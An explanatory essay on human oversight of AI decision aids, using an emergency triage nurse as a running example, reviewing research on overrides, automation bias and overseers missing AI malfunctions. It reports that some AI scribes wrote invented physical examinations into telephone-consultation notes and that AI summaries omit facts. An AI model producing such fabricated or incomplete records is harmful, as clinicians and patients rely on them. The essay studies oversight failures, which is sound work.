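# Human override of AI systems when the machine's account is more convincing than the evidence

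## What an overseer sees and what an override is

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight of an AI system as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor the system's operation and output. They intervene when professional judgement, agreed criteria or the law call for it, so that harm becomes rarer or less severe. The European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems. An overseer has to know when something is wrong, but she often learns about the case from the system she is checking, through a score, label, summary or report. When the system is wrong, its account may be wrong too, and may still look more convincing than any other evidence she has.

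In an invented example, a triage nurse in an emergency department sorts arriving patients by how urgently they need a doctor. A man in his sixties stands at her desk with a stomach ache. His pulse, blood pressure and temperature are close to normal, but he is grey and sweating, and he held on to the wall on his way in. Her screen shows "low risk", with a button beside it for changing the category.

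The man's actual condition is the *situation*, which is what the decision is about. "Low risk" is a *representation*, the system's account of that situation. His colour and his hand on the wall are *independent evidence*, which is information about the situation that the system neither produced nor selected. The screen also shows a *recommendation*, a proposal about what to do, in this case to put him in the low-urgency category and let him wait. The nurse is the *overseer*, the person whose job is to check the output and step in when needed.

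If she presses the button and picks a more urgent category, she has made an *override*, a human decision that replaces, blocks or reverses what the system recommended or did. If she finds the label odd but goes with it anyway, she has put the system's judgement in place of her own, which is *deference*, whether her reasons are good or bad. An override is not always an improvement. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested g-AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients by text and drafts a note for a supervising doctor. Across 60 scenarios with actors as patients, the supervising doctors' edits did not improve the diagnosis in 93.3% of cases and made it worse in 21.7%.

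*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a real version of the nurse's screen, which three American emergency departments introduced between 2021 and 2023. The software takes in the patient's age and sex, how he arrived, five vital signs, his main complaint and his active medical problems, but not how he looks. It estimates his chances of needing critical care, emergency surgery or admission, and converts them into a recommended level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The nurse sees the level within seconds, with a reason in plain language, and may assign a different level.

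After the tool arrived, the share of visits in levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4%. Those figures don't show how many of the extra patients were low risk. Some of the paper's authors also work for Danaher, a diagnostics company. But if the tool caused even part of the shift, the label on the screen changed what happened to thousands of people.

### Three positions

What the nurse can catch depends on where she stands in relation to the patient and the screen.

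If she sees both, she can catch a wrong input (the previous patient's blood pressure, say), a missing one (the form has no field for sweating) and a conclusion that doesn't fit the man in front of her. Some evidence suggests that looking at the patient helps a good deal. *Comparison of systematic triage with clinical assessment in prediction of short-term mortality* (Iversen, Forberg and colleagues, 2015) tested two ways of sorting patients at a Danish hospital. A phlebotomist, whose ordinary job is drawing blood, used one look and the main complaint, while a trained nurse sorted the same patients with the standard triage tool. Over 6,383 admissions, the quick look was better at predicting who would die within 30 days. Its area under the curve, a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking, was 0.73, against 0.62 for the tool. Agreement between the two methods was barely better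 than chance.

This is a short meeting abstract about a tool with no AI in it, and predicting death within a month is different from predicting who needs a doctor in the next ten minutes. A modern model with more inputs may well do better than 0.62. Still, it seems safe to say that the look carried information that the form lacked. *The Value of the First Clinical Impression as Assessed by 18 Observations* also supports this. Inability to walk, breathing pattern, lying on a stretcher and bringing a suitcase helped to predict who needed prompt attention and who needed admission. The first impression did not predict death in hospital, but few critically ill patients came through that triage desk.

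A nurse who can see both the man and the screen still misses anything that neither reveals, such as a slow internal bleed. She may also fail to use the evidence she has. Automation bias, the tendency to give automated output more weight than its reliability and the other evidence warrant, persists even when the patient is in the room.

Now move her to a telephone service where software has already questioned the man. She has a written summary and the label "low risk", and that is all. In this screen-only position she can catch a summary that contradicts itself or its own label, and claims that the setting rules out. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, give a striking case of the latter. They audited three commercial AI scribes, programs that draft the clinical note from a recorded consultation, and two of the three wrote physical examinations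 into the notes of telephone calls. Anyone who knows that the consultation took place by telephone can see that this is false. (The preprint comes from an AI evaluation company, which has an interest in finding such faults.)

Missing facts may be a more common fault in summaries than invented ones. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of 147 AI-generated chart summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 missing facts and only 5 invented ones. The difference was much smaller in a second evaluation it cites, of emergency department summaries by the older model GPT-4, where 47% of summaries left facts out and 42% invented them. Missing facts are hard to find because a reader who checks each statement in a summary against the record can catch an invented fact but not a missing one.

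An omission isn't suspicious in itself, because a good summary leaves out most of the record. Lin and colleagues compared the notes from 5,000 hospital admissions with the summaries doctors had written. The summaries directly stated 5.9% of the sentences in the notes and indirectly reflected another 30.5%. These figures rest on a language model's labels, which agreed only moderately with clinicians' labels. So if the man mentioned in the chat that he nearly fainted that morning and the summary leaves it out, the summary still looks ordinary to the telephone nurse.

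Asking a second model to check the first does not obviously help. Fox and colleagues gave eight designs of AI checker the transcript of a consultation and pairs of notes, in which one note was sound and the other had a single fault. The checkers scored the faulty note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when something had been added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when something had been removed. Guessing would give 50%. In an earlier study that the paper cites, physicians caught planted omissions about as often as other errors, so they may do better than the checkers. But a nurse who has only the summary has nothing to compare it with.

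Many real jobs fall between these two positions. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes triage at Noora Health, whose nurses answer more than 50,000 medical queries a month over WhatsApp. A language model labels incoming messages as emergencies or not and gives a rationale. The nurse never sees the patient, but the caregiver's own words give her independent, if limited, evidence, and she can flag a label that doesn't match them. The organisation uses these flags as a live measure of missed emergencies, but the measure omits any emergency that both the model and the nurse miss.

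In the remaining position, which is easy to mistake for seeing both, the nurse is back at her desk with the man in front of her, but the software chooses the questions. She asks them and types his answers. Everything she records may be true, and she heard it all herself, but the answers are not independent evidence because the system selected what she asked. If it never prompts her to ask whether the pain spreads to his back, the record will contain neither the answer nor any sign that it is missing. In this screen-led position, she can catch a wrongly recorded answer, but she has to leave the script to catch a missing question. She can still observe his sweating and colour for herself, without the software's selection.

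The choice of questions can affect how confident a later reader is about the same case. In *ELICITED*, Zhu, Shi and Zhou (2026) had eleven AI models interview the same simulated patients, built from real emergency department records. Each model started with the facts available at arrival and could ask ten questions to learn the rest. After six rounds, the models had between 52.7% and 53.9% of the facts that a patient could report. After ten, they had between 58.1% and 68.0%. A separate statistical model then estimated each patient's urgency from the facts gathered. The confidence of its estimates, which is not a measure of their accuracy, varied modestly depending on which model had asked the questions.

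g-AMIE first takes a general history, then lists candidate diagnoses and asks questions to decide between them. Vedadi and colleagues checked its interviews against ten "red flag" symptoms per scenario, warning signs that the examiners wanted covered. It covered 64.2% of them, while two groups of human clinicians working under the same restrictions covered 40.0% and 51.7%. The overseer may therefore get more facts from g-AMIE than from a colleague, but nothing on the page shows her which symptoms it missed. g-AMIE's supervising doctors could read the full transcript, which exposes a note that misreports the conversation but contains only the questions that someone asked. The screen also gave them the option to refuse the draft and follow up with the patient directly.

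### Approving and stepping in

The nurse's role in the decision is separate from what she can see of the patient. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) classify human involvement by what would happen without the person. The nurse's role is *constitutive* if the process cannot produce an effective decision until she contributes. It is *corrective* if the process produces decisions by default and she can prevent, change or override them. Baum and Laux interpret "human in the loop" as the constitutive role, which they compare to a gate, and "human on the loop" as the corrective role, which they compare to a switch.

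Whether the nurse is a gate or a switch depends on how the hospital has set up the button. If the man has no category until she confirms one, she is a gate. If the software files him as low risk and sends him to the waiting room unless she objects within a minute, she is a switch. The screen could look the same either way. A well-known scale of automation puts approval and a time-limited veto on neighbouring levels, 5 and 6, as if the machine merely had a little more authority at the higher one. Baum and Laux argue that the human's role changes in kind between them. That seems right, because if the nurse is called away, the man stays uncategorised in the first case and goes to the waiting room as low risk in the second.

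A gate need not oversee anything, because the test for a gate is purely causal. A nurse who clicks "approve" on every patient without looking up passes it, since no decision goes through without her click, whether or not she would have clicked differently had the label been wrong. For Baum and Laux, an overseer is someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor consciously and to intervene where necessary, so as to substantially reduce the risks that the AI creates. A nurse who watches the software sort patients, finds nothing wrong and leaves it alone has changed no outcome, but she may well be overseeing it, because she would have stopped a bad decision.

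In practice one person often has both roles. The nurses in the hospitals Levin and colleagues studied assign the triage level themselves, so they are part of the process and also best placed to notice when the recommendation is wrong. Gaube and colleagues give the similar example of a radiologist who uses a diagnostic system and corrects it. Baum and Laux accept combining the roles but see a conflict, because the person is checking a process she is also running. They suggest adding a structurally independent reviewer at another level who looks at patterns across many cases.

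They also raise a subtler worry, that an intensive-care clinician who has learned which patients are in danger through long use of the system's alerts can override the system and still be judging risk by its criteria. For the triage nurse, this would mean that the sweat on the man's face is evidence independent of the system, but her reading of it is less so.

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, use "control" for operational measures that prevent failures before or during use, and "oversight" for review after the fact or at the level of policy. By these definitions, a nurse who changes a category while the patient waits is exercising control, not oversight. Gaube and colleagues use "oversight" more broadly, to cover both her live override and the later review. Their usage suits her case better, because the same failure to notice a problem can defeat either one.

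That leaves three questions about the nurse and her button. Why would she accept the "low risk" label when she can see the man sweating? If she suspects the label is wrong, can she act on that suspicion in a way that changes what happens to him? And how could anyone else, such as a hospital manager or an inspector with a log full of approvals, tell whether she was using her judgement or only clicking?

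## Automation bias and how large it is

Automation bias is the tendency of trained people to follow a machine against the evidence in front of them. Psychologists who worked with pilots named it, and people still quote figures from their early cockpit experiments. Some of those figures rest on weaker evidence than their fame suggests, and several later ones measure something slightly different from automation bias.

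### What counts as automation bias

Automation bias means giving automated output more weight than it deserves. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on five studies, Skitka distinguishes two kinds of error it leads to. A person makes a *commission error* when she follows an automated instruction or warning without checking it against other available information, or despite contradictory information. The triage nurse would make one if she sent the grey, sweating man to the waiting room because her screen showed "low risk". A person makes an *omission error* when she misses a problem because the system did not detect it. The nurse would make one if she overlooked a feverish, confused patient because the software, which usually flashes an alert for suspected sepsis, did not flash one.

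Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx argue in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026) that one of these errors shows bias only if the person had access to evidence against the system's output. A telephone nurse who follows a wrong label is mistaken but not biased if she has only the label and a summary that contains no evidence against it.

Jovchevski and colleagues also exclude errors by people whose workload left them no reasonable chance to check. Their example is Lavender, a system the Israeli military used to list potential targets during the Gaza war, where analysts reportedly spent only seconds on some approvals. If the analysts had no time to verify a target, Jovchevski and colleagues attribute the resulting deaths to wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system, not automation bias. That seems right for assigning blame. But a hospital that wants to know how many wrong labels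 its staff miss has to count errors by overworked nurses too.

They then divide what remains into weak and strong automation bias. In the weak form, the person never consults the contrary evidence, like a nurse who doesn't look up from her screen. In the strong form, the person knows about the evidence and follows the system anyway. Most of the experiments below record only the final answer, so they don't show which form occurred.

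*Complacency* overlaps with the weak form but is a lapse in monitoring. After months of accurate labels, the nurse checks her patients less carefully, and she is complacent even on a day when every label is right. *Warranted reliance* can look the same as bias to an observer. If the software has a better record than the nurse on similar cases and she has no strong evidence against it, she is right to follow it, even though it will sometimes be wrong. The opposite of automation bias is *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to discount or override good automated advice, often after seeing the system make a mistake, even when it outperforms human judgement.

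Researchers agree less about the cause. In 1998 Mosier and colleagues defined automation bias as the errors that come from using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", which makes saving mental effort part of the definition. Other researchers blame overtrust, meaning more trust than the system's actual reliability justifies. Jovchevski and colleagues list a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti among the works that treat overtrust as a primary cause. The experiments don't settle the cause, so it seems better to leave it out of the definition.

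### The cockpit experiments

The most quoted figures come from *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992), in which crews handled a simulated engine fire with one of two electronic checklists or a paper one. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the automated checklist advised shutting down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% of pilots complied, although other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. With the paper checklist, 25% made the same error.

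That is a big difference, but it is weak evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues don't give the number of crews, and if there were few, 75% is a rough estimate. A quarter of the pilots without the automated checklist also picked the wrong engine, so its advice accounts for at most 50 of the 75 percentage points. A paper checklist has no sensors, so it presumably couldn't name the wrong engine. If so, the experiment compared wrong advice with no advice, and it doesn't show whether wrong advice from a co-pilot would have caused as many errors.

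A later experiment with students is more informative. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes this work, which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999. Eighty student volunteers used a basic flight simulator, half with a computer aid and half with instruments alone. Skitka's NASA report details what is almost certainly the same experiment.

Each student had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map, and respond when any of four gauges went into the red. There were 100 marker and gauge events over eight simulated flights. For half the students, the aid announced events and recommended responses, but it failed to announce six events and gave recommendations that the gauges or map contradicted on six others. The experimenters had warned these students that the aid could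 fail and that the other instruments were always accurate. The experiment is therefore an unusually clear test of the definition, because students had no reason to follow the aid when it disagreed with the other instruments.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six false instructions; 23.1% followed all six, and only one student followed none.

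It is hard to put this down to an inflated opinion of the machine. On average the students guessed that the aid was right about 81% of the time in announcing events and 82% of the time in its instructions, when the true figure for both was 94%. They thought less of it than it deserved and still followed it when they had been told the gauges were infallible. (This doesn't rule out overtrust of a less conscious kind, but it does mean that asking people how much they trust a system may be a poor way to predict whether they will check it.)

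The aided students nevertheless did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. On the 88 events where the aid worked properly, they got 83.03 right and the unaided students 71.85. The aid therefore added about 0.13 correct responses per event when it worked and lost about 0.52 per event when it failed. If those rates stayed fixed, the aid would stop improving the total score once it failed on about one event in five. The rates would probably shift, though, since people who see more failures may check more. This calculation also treats every error as equally bad, which would be a poor assumption in triage, where missing an emergency does far more harm than assigning a bed unnecessarily.

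### Radiologists and physicians

The effect was even larger in the best-known medical experiment, which Dratsch, Chen and colleagues reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a finding is. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten were all correct, to build trust in the product. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

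| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that 12 errors in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. He treats the study as evidence that radiologists are susceptible to automation bias, not as an estimate of the size of the effect in routine screening.

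There are two further problems with using the drop to measure bias. First, it compares cases with right suggestions to cases with wrong ones, so the 60-point fall among inexperienced readers combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. Second, a radiologist can't be certain of her own reading, whereas the students had perfect gauges. It is reasonable for her to give some weight to an adviser that has just been right ten times in a row, so part of the drop may reflect justified reliance on advice that happened to be wrong.

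A smaller study of brain scans avoids the mixing, because the same readers judged the same cases with and without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable when working alone, but only 23.3% when they could see the AI's marks. Moderately experienced readers went from 60.0% to 46.7%, and very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings, so the unchanged result for the most experienced group is encouraging but tentative.

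Both studies concern commission errors. For omission errors, Sánchez describes a 2026 eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors in the test set, and ten readers is a small sample. Still, the readers seem to have taken the absence of an AI mark as advice that there was no cancer.

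Language models give their output as prose, and doctors can often choose whether to consult it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with recommendations from ChatGPT-4o available alongside ordinary reference sources. Half the physicians received the model's recommendations unaltered, while the other half received a set in which the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into three of the six.

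Three physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in. The average score was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. If the averages cover all six cases, and the errors planted in three of them didn't lower scores on the other three, the physicians being tested lost an average of about 23 points on each affected case before adjustment, twice the 11.6-point difference between the averages.

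The trial doesn't show whether training in AI literacy works, because every physician had received it. They might have done even worse without it. The trial also doesn't show whether they would have done better or worse with no AI at all.

### Would a colleague have misled them as much?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. A physician who reads a false but plausible recommendation may misdiagnose a case whether the recommendation came from ChatGPT, a misprinted textbook or a respected consultant. If they are right, "automation bias" is a misleading name for much of what these experiments measure.

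Testing whether wrong advice does more harm when people believe it came from a machine requires three groups who judge the same cases. One gets no advice, one gets wrong advice that it believes came from a person, and one gets the same wrong advice but believes it came from a machine. The difference between the first two groups measures the harm done by wrong advice, and the difference between the last two measures whatever the machine adds. Without the second group, these two effects can't be separated. Skitka's report describes commission errors as logically possible only with an automated aid, but a human assistant could have given the same six false instructions.

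Researchers can easily neglect even the more basic comparison group, which gets no advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, counts an answer as automation bias if it matches the AI's incorrect suggestion. That rule includes mistakes the trainees would have made without the AI.

| Experiment | What the comparison was | Same wrong advice from a person? |
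|---|---|---|
| Mosier and colleagues, engine fire | Crews with a paper checklist | No |
| Skitka, flight simulator | Students with no aid | No |
| Dratsch and colleagues, mammograms | The same radiologists with right suggestions | No |
| Brain-scan study, false alarms | The same readers with no AI | No |
| Qazi and colleagues, written cases | Physicians with error-free AI advice | No |

Two other experiments include the comparison. Sánchez reports one from 2021, in which Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave physicians the same incorrect advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The physicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount either way, as expected if the objection is right.

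The other study is newer and much larger. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) randomly assigned 1,339 Greek teachers to one of four versions of a grading task. Every teacher saw a piece of student work with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10, from either a colleague or an AI grader. A list next to the work showed which of its five elements were correct. In the harsh versions four were correct, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient versions only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2. The teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair mark.

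When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI rather than a human. Their marks were on average 1.586 points from the fair mark under the AI label and 1.386 under the human label, a raw difference of 0.2 points, or 14%. The paper's headline figure of 22% comes from a difference of about 0.3 points after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics and location. When the proposed mark was too lenient, the averages were 1.82 for AI and 1.94 for a human. That difference was not statistically significant, but the estimate is uncertain enough that an effect as large as the one for harsh marks is still possible.

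The AI label did matter for harsh marks, even though the correct answer was on the page, but its effect was smaller than the paper's title might suggest. A teacher who left the proposed 5 unchanged would have been 3 points off. Teachers who thought a colleague had proposed it were off by almost 1.4 points on average, and the AI label added 0.2 or 0.3 points to that. It is unclear how much of the 1.4 came from the wrong mark, because no group graded this work without a proposed mark and some teachers may grade differently from the checklist.

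The reason the AI label mattered only for harsh marks is also uncertain. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers' views of the AI's ability. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou says that people read strictness as competence. But teachers on average rated the AI as less able than the human colleague in both versions, though the gap was smaller for harsh marks. They also gave these ratings after grading, so they may partly have been justifying a decision they had already made.

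A third source comparison points the other way. *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) surveyed 372 Danish primary care physicians about invented patients with possible urinary tract infections. Each physician gave a judgement, received a diagnostic signal, and then judged again. The signal was equally accurate for everyone, but some physicians were shown it as an AI prediction and others as the result of a dipstick, a urine test they use all the time. Those who saw an AI prediction changed their beliefs 41% less, and about a third of physicians largely ignored the AI tool. The study doesn't directly answer Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, because it compares AI with a familiar test and not with a person, but it is evidence against any general rule that people give extra weight to information from a machine.

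The objection looks mostly right about where the harm comes from. Wrong advice does a lot of damage, and attributing it to a machine adds no detectable damage in most cases and a modest amount in one kind of case. Automation bias can still be real, because it is defined as giving the output more weight than it deserves, and people can do that even if they overweight a colleague's advice just as much. Only the stronger claim, that people defer to machines *because* they are machines, needs a comparison with human advice.

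### Where the effect grows and shrinks

Experience protects people in some settings and not in others. More experienced radiologists were better at resisting wrong suggestions on both mammograms and brain scans. But Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors. Among the Greek teachers, years in the job made no significant difference. The extra deference to harsh AI marks appeared among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues advise caution because some of the differences between subgroups could be due to chance, though Monash Business School presents this pattern as one of the study's most striking findings.

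The form of the output probably matters too. Jovchevski and colleagues draw on a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which concluded that bias tends to be stronger when a system recommends a specific action than when it only supports the person's analysis. It also tends to be stronger when the system doesn't show how confident it is in each case. On that account, a screen that recommends letting the man wait is riskier than one that shows his vital signs and lets the nurse choose the category. A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera found automation bias even in people with only one task, such as looking for cancer on a scan.

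Some studies find that people use AI advice too little on average. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that access to the predictions didn't improve their performance on average. The radiologists also made a separate mistake by treating the AI's prediction and their own information as statistically independent. If the nurse's impression and the software's label both rest on the same normal blood pressure, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent opinions, and she may be too confident if she treats them as independent.

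People can give an AI's advice too little weight on average and still give it too much in particular cases. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people responded too weakly to the AI's predictions, mostly because they were overconfident in their own information, but also put in less effort when the AI was confident. A nurse with the same habits could ignore good advice on most days and still fail to look closely at the sweating man when the label is confident and wrong.

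## When people believe the system's account over their own evidence

Strong automation bias is harder to explain than the weak form, because the nurse has seen that the man is grey and sweating and still follows the label. Two papers from 2026 come closer to isolating the strong form than most earlier experiments. In one, doctors saw the result of every decision they made. In the other, half the participants committed to their own diagnosis before the machine gave one.

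### Labels that produce their own evidence

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked physicians to imagine treating an invented disease with a drug still in development. They told the physicians that an AI had classified each patient as having high or low sensitivity to the drug. Each physician saw one patient at a time, knowing only the label, decided whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. After 60 patients, 30 with each label, the physician rated how well the drug worked in each group, from 0 (completely ineffective) to 100 (completely effective).

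The labels were false. The first experiment had 105 physicians with an average of 13 years' experience. Whatever their label, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% recovered without it, so the right rating for both groups was the difference, 50. In the second experiment, with 118 different physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the right rating was 0.

| Experiment and label | Share treated | Expected recoveries out of 30 | Average rating | Correct rating |
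|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, "highly sensitive" | 89.3% | 19.4 | 69.5 | 50 |
| First, "lowly sensitive" | 55.7% | 14.4 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Second, "highly sensitive" | 78.3% | 21.0 | 67.6 | 0 |
| Second, "lowly sensitive" | 36.8% | 21.0 | 47.2 | 0 |

The expected recoveries follow from the average treatment rates. In the first experiment, the average physician treated 26.8 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and left 3.2 untreated. Of these, 18.8 treated patients and 0.6 untreated patients would recover, for a total of 19.4. The average physician treated 16.7 of the other 30 patients and left 13.3 untreated. Of these, 11.7 treated patients and 2.7 untreated patients would recover, for a total of 14.4.

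A physician would therefore see five more recoveries among the "highly sensitive" patients, but only because she acted on the AI's label and gave them the drug more often. If she looked only at how each group fared, she could easily take the difference as proof that the AI was right. If she had treated everyone, she could have expected 21 recoveries in each group.

She had the information to see through this, since 70% of treated patients recovered in both groups. But to notice, she had to track treated and untreated patients separately under each label, and because she followed the label, some of these categories had very few patients. The "highly sensitive" group had only about three untreated patients, so she learned almost nothing about how such patients did without the drug.

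Her evidence was also noisier than the figure of 70% suggests. If each treated patient independently had a 70% chance of recovering, and she compared 27 of them in one group with 17 in the other, the recovery rates would differ by at least 14 points about a third of the time. So if she already had some reason to trust the label, a single run of 60 patients wouldn't be overwhelming evidence against it. Part of the gap between the two ratings in the first experiment could be a sensible response to weak evidence.

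The second experiment is harder to excuse in this way. The self-confirming mechanism can't explain its results either, because 21 of 30 patients in each group recovered whatever the physician did. A typical physician left about 19 "lowly sensitive" patients untreated and would have seen about 13 of them recover anyway, which strongly suggests that the drug wasn't curing anyone. Physicians still rated the drug 47 on average for those patients and 68 for the others.

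Vinas and colleagues explain this as an illusion of causality. When doctors often give a treatment and patients often recover, the two frequently coincide, and the treatment looks effective. In the second experiment, the average physician would see about 16 treated patients recover in the "highly sensitive" group and about 8 in the other. Physicians who remembered those recoveries but forgot the untreated patients who also got better would think more highly of the drug in the first group. Physicians who gave the drug more often did rate it higher, but they may have used it more because they believed in it. The experiments weren't designed to determine which came first.

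Some physicians may have given high ratings because they were reporting how often treated patients got better instead of how much the drug added. The average ratings for "highly sensitive" patients, 69.5 and 67.6, are both close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Any physicians who did this were less wrong about the useless drug than the table suggests. But this doesn't explain why physicians rated the drug about 20 points lower for the other group, where 70% of treated patients also recovered.

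It isn't clear whether it mattered that the labels came from an AI. Neither experiment included a group of physicians who saw no labels, or a group who believed that a person had assigned them. Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in an earlier study of the general public, in which they didn't explicitly describe the labels as AI-based. In the first experiment, neither the physicians' general attitudes to AI nor their opinion of this AI's reliability had a detectable effect on how often they gave the drug.

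Vinas and colleagues also concede that the physicians may have behaved sensibly, since they knew nothing else about the disease, probably assumed that someone had validated the classification, and are trained to follow established protocols unless they have a strong reason not to. This seems a good defence of their treatment decisions, especially early on, but a weaker one of their ratings, because by then each physician had seen 60 outcomes and only had to report what she had observed.

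A false "low risk" label at the triage desk can seem correct, depending on what happens to the man afterwards. If he collapses in the waiting room, everyone learns that the label was wrong. But if he waits for three hours, gets a brief examination because his chart is marked "low risk", goes home with antacids and ends up in a different hospital that night, the first hospital's records show one more low-risk patient who went home without trouble. The nurse then has one more reason to trust the screen.

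### When the machine disagrees, who is wrong?

The physicians in those experiments had to learn about an unfamiliar disease. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) used a skill their participants already had, listening to hearts. The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 more experienced doctors. Each heard 40 recordings, with two visual displays of the sound, and classified them as normal or abnormal.

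An AI system recommended a classification for each recording. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its recommendations by hand so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with the display of a different recording, as an extra clue that the system had broken down.

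Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they listened. The other half listened first, gave their own answer and a confidence rating, and could revise both after seeing the AI's answer. Having people judge first is a form of cognitive forcing. This study is only one of several tests of that method, but its design also measures how well people do without the AI.

Across both groups, the share of correct final answers fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. The AI's accuracy fell from 90% to zero over the same blocks, so participants rejected a lot of bad advice. But in the last three blocks, their final answers were less accurate than the ones they gave before seeing the AI's, which showed no significant decline across the blocks. There were only two possible answers, and in the last block the AI always chose the wrong one, so participants agreed with it on 41.7% of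 those recordings, though they would have made some of those errors anyway.

Judging before they saw the AI's answer didn't protect people. In the last block, those who judged first got 52.1% right, against 64.6% for those who saw the AI's answer first, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. With 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, the 12.5-point gap is less than twice its standard error, so it doesn't show that judging first does harm. A large benefit in that block still looks unlikely.

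After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants reported without being asked that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% said they had noticed lower reliability.

This is less surprising given the information participants had. They don't seem to have been told the correct answers, so the main sign of trouble was how often the AI disagreed with them. If a doctor is right 80% of the time on her own (an illustrative figure) and her errors are unrelated to the AI's, the two will disagree on about 2.6 of the first ten recordings, 4.4 of the next ten, 5 of the third ten and 8 of the last. A rise from about three disagreements to four or five could easily come from a run of hard recordings. Eight should be hard to miss, but by then she has seen an apparently excellent system contradict her repeatedly over twenty recordings.

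When a person and the system disagree, the person knows that one of them is wrong but not which. The participants seem to have doubted both themselves and the system. On five-point scales, their confidence in their final answers fell from 3.39 to 3.04, and their trust in the system from 3.40 to 3.03. Among those who judged first, confidence in their initial answers also fell, although those answers hadn't become detectably less accurate.

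Schlicker and colleagues found that a drop in physicians' initial confidence showed by the third block, while a drop in their trust showed only by the fourth. They call this finding exploratory, and it seems safer to rely on the simpler result that physicians became less sure of judgements that hadn't got worse. The researchers suspect that the AI's advertised accuracy of 96% led physicians to question themselves before they questioned the AI.

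The nurse could end up in the same position. If she has disagreed with her screen four times this morning, the software may have developed a fault or she may be having a bad day. She can't tell which explanation is right unless someone tells her which of those patients turned out to be seriously ill. She also has no accuracy figure for her own judgment to compare with the software's published one.

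Over a third of the participants were still students, and 45.8% of the sample reported no professional experience, though accounting for experience didn't change the main results. The system also broke down quickly and always in the same order, and the study can't separate the effect of the mismatched displays from the effect of advice that was always wrong. Schlicker and colleagues expect fatigue and time pressure to make malfunctions harder to catch in a real clinic. They may be right, but a doctor there also has the patient's history, vital signs and appearance, which nobody in the experiment had, so the problem could be larger or smaller in practice than in the experiment.

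The paper suggests that oversight could count as successful if the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or if they at least do no worse than the person alone. Participants missed the first standard when the AI worked well, scoring 81.5% to the AI's 90%, and missed the second when it worked badly. Schlicker and colleagues therefore want hospitals and developers to share the job of finding malfunctions, because they can track results over many patients while a doctor sees one at a time.

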